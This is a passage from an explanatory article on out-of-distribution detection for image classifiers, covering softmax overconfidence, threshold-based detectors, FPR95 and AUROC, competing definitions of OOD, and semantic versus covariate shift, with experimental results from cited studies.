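# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers: semantic and non-semantic shift, and the 95% threshold

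## Image classifiers, scores and thresholds

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list set by its training data. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of web photographs, has a thousand labels. In use, classifiers also receive images that show nothing on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of finding these images and withholding a label from them. Images that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and researchers usually represent them with the classifier's own test set. The rest are OOD, although researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the line. A detector computes one number for each image, the score, and compares it with a cut-off, the threshold. Most detectors derive the score from quantities that the classifier already computes to produce a label.

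### From pixels to a label

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe such a network as two functions in sequence. A feature extractor takes the pixel values and computes the features, a list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer that summarises the image. A classification layer then combines the features into $K$ numbers called logits, one for each of the $K$ classes. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

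$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The exponentials make every probability positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Softmax thus relies on what *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption, that every example belongs to one of the predefined classes. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks computes logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is "cat". An image with little trace of any of the three classes might lower every logit by 10, to −6, −8 and −9. The probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax has no entry for "none of these", and the highest probability can never fall below $1/K$.

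Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a deep network always has a most likely class. They grant that developers can partly address this by training an extra "other" class for the unwanted things they foresee, but nobody can collect examples of every unknown object.

The probabilities are also a poor guide to whether an image is familiar. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a photograph containing both a cat and a dog. A cat–dog classifier may output 0.5 for each label, which could suggest that it recognised neither animal, although it may have found clear features of both. The same classifier must label a picture of a cactus as either a cat or a dog.

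Early experiments found that classifiers can give one class a high probability on unfamiliar images instead of spreading the probability evenly. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a small classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The predicted digit had a mean probability of 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) ran a similar test on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where an even spread would give each class 10%. The mean top probability was 82.5% on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10's own test images.

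Hein and colleagues also proved that this is to be expected of a large family of networks, those with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. For almost every starting input, one logit has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and the softmax probability of its class approaches one. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because real pixel values are bounded, but in practice the bound gave little protection. The researchers scaled up noise images until the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, forced the pixels back into the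 valid range, and still found confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

Training can remove a classifier's confidence on noise. When Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data and penalised confident labels on them, the mean top probability on noise fell to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On photographs of real objects from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with other classes, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

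The difficulty has persisted in later tests. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) built synthetic images for ImageNet-1K classifiers, including some that a camera failure might produce. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy cases, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs. Li and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the training objective. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs is not trained to learn what separates both from an airplane, and if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

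### The detector rule

A detector adds one decision before the system issues a label. A scoring function $S$ gives each image $x$ a number, with higher values meaning "more like ID data", and the detector compares that number with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{reject } x \text{ if } S(x) < \tau$$

An accepted image gets the classifier's usual label. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes a detector that works this way. It runs on top of a trained network and needs no retraining.

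The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP can work even when it is not a trustworthy probability, because the rule only requires ID images to score higher than OOD images most of the time. For example, a mean MSP of 91% on noise does no harm if nearly all real digits score 99%.

The threshold has no natural value such as 50%. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues examined two ImageNet-1K classifiers and found that, for both, the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images was a maximum softmax probability of 38%. A detector with that threshold accepts an image whose top label has a probability of only 40%.

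How a system handles a rejected image depends on the application. Bitterwolf and colleagues list three responses: the system can abstain from a prediction, ask a person to step in, or move towards a safe state. A food classifier can simply refuse a selfie, an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), but a driving system has to warn the driver and hand over control. Hein and colleagues mention redundant sensors for the car and a human doctor for a medical diagnosis. These responses take up a person's time or interrupt a journey, and they do so every time the detector rejects a familiar image by mistake.

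Classifiers with a reject option are older than OOD detection. Yang and colleagues trace them to early work on abstention, which used simpler models than neural networks, and see OOD detection as similar in spirit. The earlier work mostly aimed to avoid labels that were likely to be wrong. Bendale and Boult stress that this differs from detecting unknown classes, because a threshold on the softmax probability rejects uncertain predictions, and only a small fraction of images from unknown classes produce them.

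### Four outcomes and four measures

An image is either ID or OOD, and the detector either accepts or rejects it. By the usual convention ID is the positive class, which gives the four outcomes these names:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ID image | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| OOD image | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A "positive" here is an image that the detector accepts as familiar, whereas in medical tests and burglar alarms it is the alarm. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts and the classifier gives a known label. A false negative is a false alarm, in which the detector rejects a familiar image. A true positive can still have the wrong label, as when the detector accepts a photograph of a cat and the classifier calls it a dog.

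Four measures build on these counts:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, $TP/(TP+FN)$.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, $FP/(FP+TN)$.
- The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so that 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.
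- The FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

Some papers report the complement of the last measure, TNR@TPR95, which is the share of OOD images rejected at the same threshold.

In 2017, Liang and colleagues tested the MSP on a CIFAR-10 network, using cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as OOD data. The FPR95 was 34.7%. At the 95% threshold, such a detector accepts 950 out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but it also accepts 347 out of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures and passes them on with CIFAR-10 labels. The AUROC was 95.3%, which sounds much better, though both figures describe the same scores.

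Results depend heavily on which images are used as OOD examples. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported results for a network trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, with dogs as the OOD class. A score based on distances between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, because the features of the dogs overlapped with those of the cats.

### Where the task came from

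The experiment in its present form goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2016. They asked whether a trained classifier will mislabel a given test image, and whether that image comes from a different distribution than the training data. The second question became OOD detection. To study it, they took ID images from the training dataset's test set and used other existing datasets and random noise for OOD images. They tested the MNIST classifier on handwritten characters from Omniglot, typeface letters from notMNIST, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of random noise. They tested the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on Gaussian noise and photographs from SUN, a dataset of 397 types of scene.

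This took little computation, was easy to repeat and required no new labels. The results also showed why a misleading probability can make a useful score. The MNIST classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, yet the MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, the AUROC was 95%. The lowest AUROC among the MNIST pairs was 85%, for notMNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered the MSP as a baseline for others to surpass, and many have tried. Nine years later, Li and colleagues still counted it among the most competitive scores, even on more sophisticated benchmarks, but argued that no score in this family can be used to determine where an image came from.

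In this design, the two datasets differ in resolution, cropping and style as well as in their classes, and a high AUROC does not show which of these differences affected the score. Later researchers had to deal with this weakness.

Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, largely avoids this confusion. Its benchmarks usually split the classes of a single dataset, train the classifier on some and hold out the rest as unknowns. The field also discourages training on extra data from outside the known classes, which OOD detection permits. Yang and colleagues nevertheless hold that both fields tackle the same problem, detecting new classes while correctly labelling the known ones. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) support this view with experiments in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that methods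 that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no open-set papers at the leading conferences that used models trained on images and text together, and work on held-out classes was by then called OOD detection.

Anomaly detection is less closely related to OOD detection. It treats all normal data as one group and does not have to tell the classes within it apart. A typical use is finding defects on an assembly line, where every item is the same product and a scratch is enough to make one abnormal. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that the training data for anomaly detection may contain a few abnormal items, whereas OOD detection starts from clean data. An anomaly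 may also be just a rare specimen from the same source as the normal data, with no shift in distribution.

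## Which images count as out-of-distribution

The term "out-of-distribution" has at least three meanings in the literature. Some researchers apply it to any image from a different source than the training data. Most apply it to images of classes the classifier has no label for. A smaller group applies it to images that a particular classifier gets wrong. The definition determines whether rejecting an image counts as a success or a false alarm, and in one comparison, changing it moved a detector from last place to first.

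### Three definitions

In the literal sense, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it did not come from the training distribution, the process that generated the training images and produces some kinds of image more often than others. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) comes close to this definition, dividing all possible inputs into an in-distribution set and everything else. It counts both new classes and changed forms of known classes as OOD.

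The best argument for the distribution definition is that a developer who measures 95% accuracy on held-out test images has learned something about future images from the same source, but little about images from anywhere else. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, note that deep learning typically assumes training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which often stops being true once a sensor or a preprocessing step changes. The classifier may still label a sketch or a foggy photograph correctly, but the developer has no reason from the test to count on it. The definition also doesn't depend on the classifier's answers, so a detector built on it could in principle report a failing camera before the classifier mislabels any images.

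Under the label-set definition, an image is OOD if its true class is not among the classifier's labels. A classifier without the label "fox" will always mislabel a fox, so a photo of a fox is OOD. A sketch of a dog is not OOD for a classifier with the label "dog", because a correct label exists and the classifier should find it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, follows this definition and holds that a classifier should still recognise a blurry picture of a dog as a dog. The definition is also practical, because annotators can sort a collection of images once and the result holds for every classifier with the same labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that most work on OOD detection has followed this definition.

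The error definition depends on what the classifier does with the image. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, state it formally. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and let $y$ be the true class, which may or may not be on the label list. The correct decision $z$ is then

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

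Every image of a new class gets $z=-1$, whereas images of known classes can get either value.

The main argument for the error definition is that people want a detector to keep them from acting on wrong labels. The definition also offers a way to settle a long disagreement about images that show known classes in a changed form. Some researchers want the detector to reject all such images, while others want it to accept them all, as in the full-spectrum tests introduced by *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Averly and Chao treat both policies as special cases of their own. Accepting every changed image is right for a classifier that labels them all correctly, and rejecting every one is right for a classifier that labels none correctly, but real classifiers label only some correctly.

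### Seven images

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise ten animals from photographs, including dogs and cats but not foxes. The table shows what a perfect detector would do with seven images under each definition. The first two dogs are ordinary photographs from the same source as the training data.

| Image | Distribution definition | Label-set definition | Error definition |
|---|---|---|---|
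| A dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| A sketched dog, labelled "dog" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| A dog in fog, labelled "cat" | Reject, unless the training photographs include such fog | Accept | Reject |
| A fox | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Random noise | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A dog and a fox together, labelled "dog" | Unclear | Unclear | Accept, if "dog" counts as correct |

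The definitions agree on the ordinary dog, the fox and the noise. Noise has no true class, but researchers treat it as outside the label list. The definitions disagree on the other dog images. Only the error definition calls for rejecting the clear photograph labelled "cat", and only the distribution definition calls for rejecting the sketch that the classifier got right. The foggy dog is awkward for the label-set definition, because a perfect detector would accept the image and let a wrong label through. Supporters of that definition would blame the classifier for the error rather than the detector.

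All three definitions assume that an image shows one thing, but the picture of a dog and a fox shows two. Only the dog is on the label list. Whether the picture could have come from the training distribution depends on how the developers gathered their photographs, since a web search for "dog" may well return a few with a fox in the background. Even the error definition needs a convention about whether "dog" is a complete answer. Some detectors do address this case. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) mentions one called GL-MCM, which also examines local parts of an image because an ID image may contain OOD objects.

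### Why the distribution definition is hard to apply to one image

A distribution describes a process that produces many images, and a single image does not show which process produced it. Two photographs could match in every pixel even though only one came from the training source. Under the distribution definition, that one is ID and the other is OOD, but any detector that works from the pixels must give them the same score.

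An image's probability under the training distribution does not settle whether the image is out-of-distribution. Improbable images, which may include a dog with a strange haircut, do occasionally come from the training distribution, so a detector that rejects improbable images will sometimes reject in-distribution ones. A highly probable image can also come from a different distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but an actual sequence will almost always contain around 600, so anyone who sees 1,000 heads should suspect a different coin. Kozyra and Reinert cite earlier findings of a related problem with images, whose estimated likelihood can be a poor guide to whether their content is new.

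It is also unclear where the training distribution ends. Fog can thicken gradually, and no particular amount of it makes a photograph OOD. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand make a heap, and treats changes of both class and appearance as matters of degree. On a strict reading, every image in the ImageNetV2 test set would count as OOD, because researchers collected the set about a decade after ImageNet, using similar criteria but a different process. Few users would want a detector to reject the whole set. In Averly and Chao's 2023 experiments, a detector using the MSP, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet's own test images, also accepted 93.9% of ImageNetV2. The classifier, a standard 50-layer network called ResNet-50, labelled 72.4% of the newer images correctly, compared with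 76.1% of the original ones.

The definition works better for groups of images than for single images. Given a thousand images from a hospital's new scanner, a statistician can compare their average properties with those of the training data and may detect a change that no single scan would reveal. A detector that must accept or reject each image as it arrives does not have this advantage.

### What the label-set definition leaves out

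Under the label-set definition, a person can usually tell whether an image is out-of-distribution by looking at it, without knowing where it came from. The difficult cases are mostly about what the labels mean. ImageNet-O, whose classes are supposed to be new to ImageNet classifiers, includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is one of ImageNet-1K's thousand labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found other classes with different names whose pictures people cannot reliably tell apart, such as violin and viola. They also describe a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as an unusual example of a known class. They spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes by hand for their own test set to avoid such ambiguities.

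The more serious objection is that this definition requires the detector to accept ID images that the classifier mislabels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The ResNet-50 above mislabelled 239 of every 1,000 ImageNet test images. A detector that accepts 95% of these images rejects 50. Even if all 50 were mislabelled, the detector would still accept the other 189 errors, or 79% of the total, and these acceptances would count as correct under the usual measures.

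Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, object that the convention rewards the wrong behaviour. When the classifier mislabels a test image, a low score from the detector is a useful warning, but the evaluation counts it against the detector. A detector that gives the same image a high score does better in the evaluation, even though it fails to warn the user.

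### An answer that changes with the classifier

The error definition handles these mistakes, but under it the same image can be OOD for one classifier and ID for another. In 2023, Averly and Chao tested two networks on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the images correctly. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, labelled 60.6% correctly. At least 24% of the images are therefore OOD for the first network and ID for the second.

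Defining OOD images as those the classifier gets wrong makes detectors hard to compare. Annotators cannot prepare a fixed collection of OOD images, because every retraining changes which images belong in it. Detectors attached to different classifiers face different tasks, and one may score well because its classifier's errors are easy to spot. Under this definition, the detector should also accept a picture so foggy that it contains almost no usable information, provided the classifier correctly guesses "dog". And the word "distribution" loses most of its ordinary meaning when a typical photograph from the classifier's own test set counts as OOD because the classifier mislabels it.

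Averly and Chao regard the dependence on the model as an advantage, because a robust classifier should label sketches that a weak one should decline, so no single decision is right for every classifier. Their experiments partly support this. With the same type of threshold, an MSP detector accepted 71.6% of the renditions for the standard network and 92.3% for CLIP. If the aim were to reject all renditions, CLIP would look worse, even though it recognises far more of them. Among the other networks in the study, however, higher accuracy on renditions often came with more rejections.

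### Counting the classifier's errors

Averly and Chao's study covered six classifiers, five scores and thirteen datasets. The ID images came from ImageNet-1K, four datasets showed known classes in a changed form, and eight showed new classes. Besides the two networks already mentioned, the classifiers were a smaller and a larger ResNet, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, and a different type of network, a vision transformer. The five scores, none of which required retraining, were the MSP; the maximum logit, which skips the softmax; the energy score, which combines all the logits; GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients; and ViM, which combines logits with features.

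Averly and Chao mainly changed the threshold. The usual FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of all ID test images, while theirs accepts 95% of the ID images that the classifier labels correctly. They then measured separately how many mislabelled ID images, mislabelled changed images and images of new classes were accepted.

Moving the threshold alone changed the ranking of the scores. The figures below are false positive rates (lower is better) from 2023 for the standard ResNet-50 on a difficult set of new classes, chosen because they are close to ImageNet's own, as a wolf is close to a dog.

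| Score | Threshold accepts 95% of all ID images | Threshold accepts 95% of correctly labelled ID images |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| Maximum logit | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Energy | 83.9% | 72.3% |
| ViM | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| MSP | 84.5% | 65.2% |

The MSP moved from last place to first and GradNorm from first to last, although the OOD images and their scores were the same in both columns. Mislabelled ID images tend to have a low MSP, so a detector that has to accept most of them needs a low threshold, which also lets in many images of new classes. When the evaluation no longer requires the detector to accept most mislabelled images, the threshold can rise. GradNorm separates correct from incorrect labels poorly, so it gains little from the change.

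Part of the MSP's improvement comes from rejecting more images of known classes. At the higher threshold, out of 1,000 ImageNet test images, the MSP detector rejected about 38 that the classifier had labeled correctly and 92 that it had labeled incorrectly, while the GradNorm detector rejected about 38 and 25. Which column of the table is appropriate depends on what the detector is for. Under the label-set definition, all of these rejections are false alarms, about 130 for MSP and 63 for GradNorm. Under the error definition, each detector raised about 38 false alarms, and MSP caught almost four times as many mistakes.

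The MSP also had the lowest rate of wrongly accepted ID images on all six classifiers, and it was generally best at separating correctly labelled changed images from mislabelled ones. On the renditions, with the standard ResNet-50, it accepted 86% of the correctly labelled images and 34% of the mislabelled ones. The maximum logit accepted only 5% of the mislabelled images but also rejected half of the correctly labelled ones. For new classes, the best score varied with the classifier. More accurate classifiers usually made every part of the task easier, but there were exceptions. For example, the network trained with the newer recipe was more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, but its errors were harder to detect.

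Zhu and colleagues had reached similar conclusions a year earlier in a larger study, with 45 classifiers, nine scores and eight test sets. In their human-centric evaluation, they checked whether a classifier's label matched what a person would expect, using the annotators' label as the expectation. They set the threshold using training images that the classifier labelled correctly. The detection error rate is the share of all test images on which the detector either rejects an image with a correct label or accepts one with a wrong label. Four of the test sets contained only new classes. The others were ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and a set of artificially corrupted photographs.

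A preliminary test with a ResNet-50 in 2022 compared the MSP with GradNorm on the four sets of new classes. The MSP's FPR95 was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55 points better when only the correctly labelled images did. In Averly and Chao's results for a ResNet-50 and the same four sources, GradNorm's average lead only shrinks, from about 28 points to 9. Both studies support the claim that mislabelled ID images distort the usual ranking, but by how much remains uncertain.

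Averaged over all eight test sets, no score beat the MSP consistently by a wide margin, and the best score depended on the threshold. With a threshold that accepted 99% of correctly labelled training images, the MSP had the lowest average error rate on the ResNet-50, at 31.6%, compared with 34.8% for ReAct, a method that limits unusually large features before computing a score. At 95%, ReAct had the lowest rate, at 20.9%, compared with 22.1% for the MSP. The same reversal occurred on VGG19, an older network. The stricter 95% threshold accepted fewer images of new classes but rejected more correctly labelled photographs, so the MSP's error rate on ImageNet's own validation images rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%.

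The choice of classifier mattered more than these differences. At the 99% threshold, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images had an error rate of 24.8% on SENet154, lower than the MSP's 28.7%. On the ResNet-50, its error rate was 69.2%, more than twice the MSP's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the detector and the classifier together, and that researchers may have overestimated their progress since the MSP. The second conclusion fits Li and colleagues' 2025 assessment of the MSP.

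### Two jobs for a detector

The other scores may still be useful despite these results. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that new-class detection and failure detection are separate tasks, each with its own uses. New-class detection is useful for collecting data and for systems that keep learning after deployment. For example, a team that wants to extend its animal classifier needs a detector that finds pictures of foxes and other missing species, without mixing in dogs that the classifier mislabelled. Failure detection helps users decide whether to trust a label, so it should flag mislabelled dogs as well as mislabelled foxes.

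One score can be better than another at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures, even though both tasks require rejecting images of new classes. Experiments from 2023 tested nine scores on 13 ImageNet classifiers, using new classes whose images otherwise resembled ImageNet's. For new-class detection, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 80.5%, compared with 79.8% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For failure detection, the MSP had 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%.

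The maximum logit differed from the MSP mainly in giving higher ranks to ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. These images count as ID in new-class detection, so ranking them higher improves the result, even though in failure detection they are the mistakes that the detector should catch. The two scores ranked images of new classes almost identically, so the maximum logit was no better at recognising them. The MSP was slightly better at ranking correctly labelled ID images high.

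Separating new-class detection from failure detection is a good answer to the objection that the label-set definition ignores ordinary errors, but only if researchers keep to it, and many have not. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observe that earlier papers often tested new-class detection but presented it as a way to prevent model failures. A paper that makes that claim also has to count wrong labels on known classes.

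The error definition does not determine what a developer should do with a rejected image. A fox may call for a new label, a dog that the classifier mislabels for more training data, and a foggy picture for a cleaner lens. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that, for changed images, the appropriate response can differ even between shifts of the same type. The definition also does not provide a detector that meets it. Averly and Chao deliberately proposed no new score, and *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits their model-specific framework with revealing problems in existing methods but finds no solution in it.

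Kozyra and Reinert took up that side of the problem in 2026. They want a detector to respond to a change in the data only if the change affects the deployed model. Let $p$ be the density of the training images, $q$ the density of the images in use, and $f$ one of the model's outputs. Their measure satisfies

$$T = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\Big[\nabla f(x) \cdot \big(\nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)\big)\Big]$$

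The first factor describes how strongly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and the second describes the direction in which the new data differ from the old. If the data shift only in directions that do not affect the output, the product is zero, however large the shift. In a simple experiment with two input variables, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in different directions. The prediction error and their measure both peaked when the shift followed the direction to which the model was most sensitive, while a score based on density alone hardly varied. On image benchmarks, the method was competitive with established scores, and its gains depended on the type of shift. It does not fully implement the error definition, because the measure is zero whenever $p$ and $q$ are the same, however many ordinary mistakes the classifier makes.

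In 2025, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stated that OOD detection aims specifically to find new classes, and that changed images of known classes are ID because the classifier should be able to label them. Their detector averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: one trained in the usual way, one that uses CLIP with only the class names, and one trained on CLIP's features. They report better and more robust detection than earlier methods, including in tests where corrupted and restyled images count as ID. They also measure how often the combined classifier labels known classes correctly, which they say earlier studies of CLIP-based detection had overlooked.

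## Semantic and non-semantic shift

An image can be unfamiliar because of what it shows or because of how it looks. For the classifier with ten animal labels, a photograph of a fox is a semantic shift and a sketch of a dog is a non-semantic shift. A sketch of a fox is both. Many test sets also combine the two shifts, so a detector that responds mainly to appearance can seem good at finding new classes. Since 2020, researchers have varied class and appearance separately and found that many detectors respond more strongly to appearance.

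### Formal definitions

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, define the shifts by comparing labels. Let $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$ be the classifier's label list and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}}$ the set of true classes in the new data. The new data come from a different distribution than the training data, and

$$\text{semantic shift: } \mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}} = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{non-semantic shift: } \mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}} = \mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$$

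Semantic shift means that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets have no classes in common. Non-semantic shift means that the classes are the same but appear in another form, such as cartoons or sketches.

Many researchers use the term "covariate shift" for non-semantic shift. In its strict sense, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) follows, covariate shift requires two conditions:

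$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

The first condition means that the mix of images has changed, and the second means that each image still has the same correct label. A sketch of a dog meets both conditions because the training data contained no sketches, but "dog" would always have been the correct label for it.

These conditions do not rule out new classes. Adding foxes also changes $p(x)$, because the training data contained no pictures of them. If $y$ can stand for any class that people might name, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, since people would have called the animal a fox during training as well. Foxes would then count as covariate shift in the strict sense. To exclude them, the definition has to refer to the label list, as Hsu and colleagues' definition does.

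In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave two definitions of semantic shift. The first requires $p(y \mid x)$ to change while $p(x)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this describes relabelling, in which the same images arrive but their correct labels have changed. It excludes the arrival of a new class, such as foxes, because the new images would change $p(x)$.

Their other definition works better. It assumes that a hidden cause $z$ produces both an image and its attributes, which can be as simple as colour or as specific as the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes $Y_S$ determine the category. The covariate attributes $Y_C$ can vary freely without changing it. This gives two separate axes:

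$$\text{semantic shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \qquad\qquad \text{covariate shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose perception system learned to recognise cars in daylight. For this system, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. A definition that requires every shift to be only one or the other cannot describe the last case.

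The formula for semantic shift still covers more than most researchers intend. If dogs make up 10% of the training images and 50% of the images the classifier sees in use, the distribution of semantic attributes has changed, although no new class has appeared. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore also require new classes in the test data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats a change in class proportions as a third type, label shift, and does not consider it further.

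The covariate axis also covers very different kinds of change. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, distinguish a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches, from a change in sensor conditions, such as a different camera, poor lighting or noise. They focus on sensor changes and define them without labels. A filter splits each image into a blurred version, which holds the coarse content, and the fine detail that the blur removed. They define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of the coarse content, and covariate shift as a change in the detail that accompanies a given coarse content. This definition works for noise, which mostly affects fine detail. It works less well for exposure, because uniformly brightening a photograph changes its coarse content and would count as a semantic shift.

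### Photographs and sketches

Hsu and colleagues tested the two shifts separately in 2020 on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and several styles. Four styles had class labels at the time: photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. They put the first 173 classes in split A and the other 172 in split B, and trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, only on the photographs in split A ("real-A"). The network correctly labelled 73.6% of the test photographs from those classes.

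All other subsets served as OOD data. The photographs in split B ("real-B") differ from the training data in class, the sketches in split A ("sketch-A") differ in style, and the sketches in split B ("sketch-B") differ in both. The experiment compared the MSP with three other methods. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. DeConf-C, Hsu and colleagues' own method, changes the classification layer so that each logit is a ratio of two learned quantities. None of the methods used OOD images for tuning. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of OOD images rejected at the 95% threshold (TNR@TPR95), both in percent and averaged over three runs.

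| OOD images | What is new | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | Class | 75.1 / 15.3 | 69.9 / 15.4 | 53.6 / 5.1 | 69.8 / 14.0 |
| sketch-A | Style | 75.5 / 20.1 | 80.7 / 31.2 | 59.5 / 7.3 | 84.5 / 37.5 |
| sketch-B | Class and style | 81.8 / 25.2 | 85.7 / 36.8 | 60.4 / 7.6 | 89.1 / 44.1 |

Random scores would reject 5% of the OOD images, so the Mahalanobis method was close to chance on real-B. But its AUROC on random noise was above 99%.

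Hsu and colleagues concluded that new classes in a familiar style are hardest to detect, known classes in a new style are easier, and images with both changes are easiest. ODIN and DeConf-C clearly fit this order, with AUROCs 11 and 15 points higher, respectively, on sketch-A (known classes, new style) than on real-B (new classes, familiar style). The MSP fits it less well because its AUROC was almost the same on both sets, although it rejected more of the sketches at the 95% threshold.

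The MSP also had the highest AUROC on real-B. The other methods did better only when the style changed. Sketch-A contains known classes in a new style, so rejecting its images counts as a success only if the aim is to reject such images. The class hardly mattered for quick drawings, where DeConf-C had an AUROC of 96.9% for known classes and 97.4% for new ones. A detector can therefore do very well on quick drawings of new classes without detecting that the classes are new.

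The experiment used one network and one division of the classes. It also didn't measure the two changes on a common scale, and a sketch may differ more from a photograph than one everyday object does from another. Wang and colleagues' 2024 results showed the opposite pattern, with changes in appearance harder to detect than new classes. For a ResNet-50, the average AUROC of the MSP was 75.5% on tests with a changed appearance and 80.7% on tests with new classes. Artificially corrupted photographs, at 64.6%, were harder to detect than any of the new classes. How difficult a shift is to detect depends on its size as well as its type.

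### New classes without a new style

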